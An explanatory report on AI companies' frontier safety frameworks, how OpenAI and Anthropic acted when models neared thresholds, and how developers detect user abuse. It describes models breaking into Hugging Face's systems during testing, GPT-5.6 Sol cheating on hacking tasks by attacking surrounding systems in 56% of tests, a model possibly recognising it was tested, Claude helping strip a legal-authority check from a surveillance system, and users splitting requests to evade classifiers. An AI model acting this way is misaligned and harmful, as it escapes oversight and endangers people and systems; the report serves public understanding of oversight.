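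In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own. The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" capability levels to spot less extreme risks earlier.

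### The spread to other companies and to China

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The nine after the first three were Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI, the Canadian company Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

The frameworks cover safeguards more consistently than conditions for stopping release or development. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

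The companies' rules also differed greatly. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, while Amazon promised only not to deploy. Meta's strictest threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so it might not cover a model if other tools already made the same attack possible. Magic proposed unusually concrete figures for hacking, such as a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find a new software flaw. Cohere focused on more ordinary harms, including malicious software, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

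The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a framework with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, and applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable outcomes. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and is suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

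The laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-copying, and collusion between AI systems. It placed none in the red zone. All the models came from other organisations, so the exercise shows that the method has spread to China, but not that Chinese companies have committed to following it.

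### Why companies adopted frameworks

The frameworks spread partly through imitation. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' responsible scaling policies in its first framework and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. In 2025 OpenAI noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing risks. The Shanghai laboratory cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR.

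Anthropic credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, now called METR, with developing the idea of tying safeguards to capabilities and with advising on Anthropic's own policy. METR introduced the idea publicly in 2023. Companies that appear to have copied Anthropic may therefore have been following METR's advice.

Governments also influenced these frameworks from the beginning. In 2023 the British government promoted "responsible capability scaling" before its international summit on AI safety. OpenAI described its new Preparedness team in a statement for that summit, several weeks before publishing its framework. Google DeepMind used the British term in 2024 to describe the thinking behind its own policy.

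The summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks, best explains why frameworks later spread. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts Google DeepMind as the third frontier company to adopt one, so the other nine companies on METR's list came later. Google DeepMind published its framework a week before the summit and planned to discuss it there, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. One commentator, in the post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped that the framework was so short because the company had rushed to publish it before the summit. But the pledge cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI adopted frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the pledge, but only twelve had published a framework.

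Companies may also have wanted to prepare for regulation, or to influence it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its commitments reflected "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. This is direct evidence for only one company, and most of the frameworks appeared before any law required them. California has since required large developers to publish and follow a framework, which gives them a strong reason to keep the policies they already have. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most such risk management was still voluntary.

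There is less evidence that concern for reputation or demand from customers led companies to write these frameworks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it wanted the public, governments and other companies to be able to trust that it followed its policy, which suggests some concern for reputation, but it did not mention customers there. Business customers might well prefer a supplier with a published safety policy, but nothing in the frameworks shows that this led a company to write one.

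### Objections to the thresholds

Critics complain that the thresholds are vague. Companies write that a model must not "significantly" help a novice or provide "meaningful" uplift, but two honest people could disagree about whether the same test results show that it does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's first framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but called it "very vague" in several places. Mowshowitz also thought the critical thresholds were too high and warned that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

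Developers mostly admit that their thresholds are imprecise and say they don't yet know enough to make them precise. OpenAI described its own thresholds as "speculative" and promised to refine them as research advanced. Microsoft argued in its framework that describing thresholds in words gives useful flexibility while people are still learning how to assess these risks. Precise thresholds can also turn out to be wrong. A rule tied in 2023 to a score on a biology quiz would have become meaningless once the leading models reached top scores on such tests. But flexible wording gives the most freedom to the people who want to release the product.

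A related objection is that companies seldom state how much risk they will accept. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 both gave figures for the size of a catastrophe, but neither gave the maximum probability it would accept. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an attack that killed 5,000 people, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be one death every two years. A company that promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk has not told the public which of these it would tolerate. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the world's risk management frameworks as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

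xAI is a partial exception. METR quotes its rule that a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry in an internal test. A second limit requires a dishonesty rate below one half on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can understand these figures easily, but they measure the model's answers and not the harm that follows. The first limit is also looser than it sounds. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a persistent user would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts.

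Developers can reply that nobody yet knows enough to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and the inconclusive wet-lab trial of 2025 supports them. Because an invented probability would look falsely precise, they have good reason to publish a wide range, but they can still say what level of risk they consider too high. Google DeepMind's first framework came close by proposing to keep incidents "below a prespecified amount", but it did not publish the amount. In 2026, Anthropic introduced reports meant to quantify its models' risks.

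### Harms outside the frameworks

The frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, most of which involve an outsider misusing the model to build weapons or attack computers. Critics worry that other harms therefore get less attention. This criticism was sharpest when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Fortune reported criticism that testing for disinformation, once mandatory, had become voluntary. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework and that other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also thought it was a mistake to prepare only for dangers that someone can describe in detail, particularly with models that act on their own.

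OpenAI replied that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would replace the tests with rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get the attention they deserved. Anthropic had made a similar point in 2023, when it described its policy as an addition to its work on misinformation, bias and privacy.

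A company can reasonably keep its catastrophe policy short, since it will soon stop taking the rule seriously if it must halt development over every harm. Persuasion is also hard to class as dangerous in itself. Fortune noted that researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. But investigating abuse is a different safeguard from testing a model before release, because it begins only after people have the model and does not oblige the company to hold anything back. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in 2025, which suggests that a company can at least try to write a threshold for it, although DeepMind labelled that threshold exploratory.

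## What companies did when models reached the thresholds

In the first cases, it was less clear whether a model had passed a threshold than companies had assumed when they wrote their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic had a model that did well enough in biology to worry its testers, and in July OpenAI had one too. Neither company could show whether its model was dangerous or safe. Both added the stronger safeguards and released their models.

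### Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its policy required at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model needed them if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2 safeguards.

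Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, the company could have sold it without them for months while it ran more tests.

The ASL-3 standard covers both theft of the model's weights and misuse by people who access the model through Anthropic's servers, mainly attackers with modest resources who want a chemical or biological weapon. To meet the misuse requirements, Anthropic used *classifiers*, separate models that read what a user asks and what Claude answers, and block anything that looks like help with such a weapon. The classifiers can block an answer even when a user has tricked Claude into giving it.

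In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had put its safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies had since added similar classifiers. It credited its policy, which had made staff treat the safeguards as a condition of launch. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, since such classifiers take a long time to build and Anthropic had them ready when it released Opus 4.

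The precaution did little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to convince governments and competitors to act. A company that says only that it can't rule out a risk has a weak case for asking others to accept the same burdens.

### OpenAI's first High ratings

In June 2025 OpenAI said that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described its preparations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

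Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For ChatGPT agent, it trained the model to refuse more requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower, more capable model then judged whether the answer was dangerous. With these safeguards in place, OpenAI offered the product to paying subscribers.

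In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began its trusted-access pilot for security workers the same month. By the summer, its main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also rated High in cybersecurity. High had become a normal rating for a leading model. OpenAI fully expected to launch models with this rating, but it had to take certain precautions first.

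### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required precautions and committed the company to pausing if they were not ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which does not contain the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

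| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training and release, with an exception in a footnote | No promise to pause |
| Guarding weights against hostile states (RAND Security Level 4) | Anthropic's own commitment, for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels ahead | Set out for the next level only |
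| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic itself will keep at least the ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could sabotage the development of later models, Anthropic will publish details of the model's abilities and of how it monitors them. Its recommendations to the industry are much more demanding. For example, it says developers whose models reach certain thresholds should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more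 likely. Anthropic says it will strive for these measures, but it promises to adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, as well as the earlier references to cyberattacks, and gave no explanation. Six weeks later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

The new policy makes up for some of this by making Anthropic's goals and progress public. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Another is to publish proposals for laws that become stricter as the risk rises. Anthropic says none of these goals is a hard commitment.

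Anthropic must explain in its *Risk Reports* how its models' abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards relate to one another, and how much risk remains. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by saying that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Outside review is compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report.

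### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic gave several reasons. The tests had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that RAND's highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

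Its main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped and the others carried on, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Many people at rival companies could say the same about their own companies, so the argument leads more naturally to regulation than to trusting any one company.

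The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences should make an honest assessment easier, but it also means that much less happens when the result is bad.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some people accused Anthropic of making its commitment look more binding than it was. The first version of its policy, in 2023, allowed the company to relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. But this exception was in a footnote, while the main text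 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Williams and Freund think that many readers took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The footnote is a weak defence, because few people would expect it to reverse the document's best-known sentence, but it does show that the promise had been conditional for sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before its models reached the levels where it would have.

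Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have lost it its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Anthropic had also kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones if the cost was similar.

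Williams and Freund still worried that a company that publishes a report conceding that the risk is too high, and then releases the model, would probably face less scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators than one that releases a model after promising to pause. They also worried that other companies, which had copied much of Anthropic's original policy, might now weaken their own without adding any transparency. Another concern was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggested commitments that would have been easy for Anthropic to make, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in the Roadmap. They added that if competition was the real problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for strong regulation.

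### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework still had a rule that could interrupt development. A model rated High needed adequate safeguards before release, but a model rated Critical needed them during development, even if the company never planned to release it. A model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage during testing, or after someone stole it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them (*zero-day exploits*) without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from start to finish, given only a general goal.

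On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It tightened the encryption and protection of Astra's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent. Any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

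It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI was already tightening security on its research systems as a result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the threshold and the break-in as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for its successes, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

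Some effects clearly came from the finding about Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring when its stronger models used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to systems that met those rules.

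OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

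The July incident also showed that safeguards tied to estimates of a model's ability are not triggered when the company's estimate is too low. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not under this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

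### The evidence for Critical and the terms of release

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to get that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. On that version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

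OpenAI also had experts assess Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, the model combined flaws so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control. The attacks were impressive but covered only two kinds of target, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI could have used that word to keep Astra at High, but it chose the stricter reading.

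Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI had also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI kept separate classifiers around the model, made it more cautious with users it considered risky, and looked for abuse spread across several conversations.

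OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might attack something without being asked to. The company gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks on which they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, though it may have recognised that it was being tested. For the public version of Astra, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and automatically stop actions that look unauthorised.

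OpenAI warned that the checks could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and that a task running through the API would end. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities at first, and more defenders would get access later. Fortune (2026) described this as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy. OpenAI had delayed Astra, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and soon put the model on general sale as GPT-6 Astra.

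OpenAI made the final judgement itself. It had planned for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's abilities, but the framework doesn't let outsiders veto a release. Outsiders could see that the safeguards were stronger, but the framework set no fixed standard to measure them against.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to better reflect what future models could do and where they would run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document.

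The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest edition of the framework, and OpenAI used its thresholds to rate Astra in September. On 18 November the company published related rules that divide its safeguards into those for research, for use inside the company and for release to customers. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). These rules cover some of what OpenAI had promised for the rewrite and may turn out to be part of it, but they describe safeguards and don't set new thresholds.

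### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company mainly wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could be longer if progress by January was disappointing.

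Anthropic also held back products because of misuse. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining*, the pause was to last until the classifiers against misuse were better, and some launches had already been delayed. Anthropic did not say which models were late or by how much.

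Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security work and planned to move more than 100 others. It also planned to run its most sensitive models on heavily isolated computers. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei did not say how serious they were, and argued that the number mostly reflected how much AI can now find at any company. The company also introduced a rule that staff must wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

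Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic expects them to recover part of the lost time. Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham pause.

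Anthropic delayed because it had not yet met a higher standard of security and alignment, which it had recently decided to require before training its next generation of models. No published threshold required the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's new measures as first steps that Amodei hoped to formalise over time. Cornelißen notes that he presented most of them as experiments or single decisions. Anthropic could therefore end the delay, or never repeat it, without breaking its written policy.

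Amodei called for a law, binding on all developers, that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had once promised to do something close to this alone, and the proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. OpenAI said that it too had interrupted training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety, according to Cornelißen.

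### When a written threshold changed the outcome

Astra is the clearest case of a threshold changing what a company did. OpenAI's framework had required safeguards during the development of Critical models since April 2025. As soon as OpenAI could not rule out that rating for Astra, it stopped work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. The Hugging Face incident might have led to many of the same controls within a few weeks, even without the rating. But OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its other models, and the rating is the obvious explanation.

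The ASL-3 and High thresholds probably changed which safeguards the companies built, and when. Anthropic says so directly about its classifiers. There is less reason to think the thresholds kept either company from selling a model it wanted to sell, since both companies launched their models with the safeguards already running.

Anthropic made two of its most costly decisions without relying on a written threshold. It withheld Mythos, for four months by Amodei's account in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, when its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy also contained no promise to pause when the company delayed training in November. A company can evidently show restraint without a rule, but it is then relying on the judgement of its current executives, who may be replaced or change their minds.

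These are also the cases that companies chose to announce. A company could read an ambiguous test as showing that its model was below the threshold and release it with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic admitted that its old policy gave it a reason to do this. The public would probably never hear of such a decision. The Risk Reports may reveal these decisions in future, if someone outside the company can check the reports.

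## Detecting and reporting abuse by users

Developers can't predict everything that millions of customers will try from tests before release, so they also look for abuse once a model is in use. In 2021, OpenAI was already using software to scan GPT-3's traffic for banned uses. By 2026, the largest developers employed investigators who traced abusive accounts to the people behind them and published some of their findings.

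### From a broken rule to a ban

The process starts with a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Customers accept the policy when they sign up. Anthropic's, for example, forbids designing weapons and profiling people without their consent. A separate rule excludes customers in countries where the company doesn't offer its service, including China, Russia and Iran.

Classifiers then block individual answers or flag an account for a person to review. After that, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers and policies, and sometimes tell governments or other companies.

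Investigators also look for linked accounts, because a determined abuser rarely relies on one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. In another case, about 70 news websites looked independent but used the same hosting, which led investigators to a single account at a French advertising agency.

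AI developers get some leads from outside the company. Of the nine influence campaigns that Anthropic described, it found two through tips, one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. When a crime has victims, Anthropic may contact them, as it did after the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude to break into businesses and steal customer data.

### Why rare abuse is hard to find

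Most users do nothing wrong, which makes abuse hard to find even with an accurate classifier. In this invented example, a company handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

The classifier therefore flags 95 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged conversations are harmful:

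95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.009

If each conversation came from a different person and the company banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban about 105 innocent people for every guilty one. This is because the abuse is so rare. If 10,000 of the conversations were harmful, the same classifier would flag about 9,500 of them and 9,990 innocent ones, so nearly half of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

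The company needs a second review before it acts. Reading all 10,095 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, so it might first pass them to a slower, more accurate model. If that model keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the innocent ones, human reviewers would receive about 186 conversations, 86 of them harmful. That is a manageable number, but the company would now miss 14 harmful conversations, compared with five using the first classifier alone.

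A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. It is less likely to repeat them if it uses different evidence, such as the rest of the user's account.

### Abuse that looks harmless piece by piece

Many harmful conversations don't look harmful. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and had split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user broke the work into small programming jobs.

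An even harder case involved a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played over 4,700 invented people on them, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as entirely human. Its instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic notes that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any conversation. Even an accurate classifier would miss this kind of fraud if it read one conversation at a time, so investigators have to examine payments, network addresses and what the customer's product tells the public.

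### When to tell the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager who was describing gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

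The classifier had worked, so the dispute was over what people decided afterwards. OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the police, according to TechCrunch's account in the AI Incident Database, *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI.

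In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained why the company had not referred the account. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rules then required for a referral. OpenAI had since made the rules more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account. OpenAI also discovered, only after the killer's name became public, that the killer had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

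A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Edelson reports OpenAI's argument that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Some caution is reasonable because most people who write about violence will never commit any, and each loosening of the rule sends police to more of them. But the old rule required detail that a reviewer would seldom see in a chat. O'Leary promised to work on the criteria with Canadian officials and experts, and on transparency about how the company reports to police. If OpenAI publishes how many people it refers and what police find, outsiders will be able to judge whether the new threshold is better.

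### Innocent users and privacy

Companies can't investigate abuse without reading some private conversations. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, which keep no record of what they send. Anthropic found that people it had tried to exclude were reaching Claude through such services, and it now thinks it must retain some data to offer Claude's strongest biological abilities safely. Keeping data would help investigators, but a law firm or a hospital may have good reasons to want no record.

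Investigators also see data from people who never chose to use the developer's service. When several Chinese AI companies secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, partly for distillation, Anthropic received names, email addresses and business secrets from people who thought they were using another company's model.

Bans can affect the wrong people. If a criminal steals a customer's API key, the password that lets a program use the model, the criminal's abuse looks like the customer's own, and banning the account cuts off the victim. Rules about location can also exclude people who mean no harm. Anthropic banned two researchers who were redesigning toxins and venoms, largely for medical purposes, on the grounds that they were in excluded regions. It writes that it doesn't claim the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. In a 30-day sweep of accounts tied to institutions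 of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A location rule is easier to apply than a rule about intent, which a company can rarely prove from a technical conversation. But it excludes honest researchers along with dangerous ones. Anthropic's report includes no figures for wrongful bans or successful appeals, so outsiders can't work out how often its investigators make mistakes.

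### How public reports began

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models to look things up, translate and fix code. Microsoft had not seen any especially new kinds of attack. OpenAI has published regular reports on abuse since then.

Anthropic followed in March 2025 with a report on a business that ran fake political personas for paying clients. In August it reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a suspected Chinese state group that had Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

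Google reported a similar change over 2025. Early in the year, state-backed hackers used AI mainly to save time and mostly failed to bypass its safeguards or do anything new, according to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*. Within months, some attackers had moved to much more automated methods. In May 2026, Google announced it had found the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI.

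### Anthropic's report of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published its longest report so far, on abuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It covered seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The users included suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware companies, propaganda offices and lone activists.

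A French-speaking activist using stolen API keys targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist also used Claude to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement, and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.

Anthropic found that a single subscriber had designed a system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. At the user's request, Claude had helped remove the step that checked for legal authority before the system produced a dossier on someone. Anthropic banned the user, which stopped further design work but not the surveillance, because the agency runs the system on its own computers with a different model.

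People can return quickly after being banned, as the biology cases show. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of scientists in excluded countries covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days, and later changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

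### Judging how much the model helped

For cyberattacks, Anthropic judges uplift by whether the model let an attacker work faster, reach more victims or do more to each one. Its evidence includes an intruder who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic judged that a researcher studying bird flu had received mostly clerical help, because its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models.

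These are expert judgements, without the comparison groups that the laboratory and planning trials had. Nobody knows how far the French-speaking activist would have got without Claude. Anthropic's cases support the claim that a few people can now do work that used to take a team. That is narrower than Anthropic's own conclusion, which CyberScoop led its coverage with, that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The attackers relied on familiar methods, and several of the weapons developers already had expertise and hardware.

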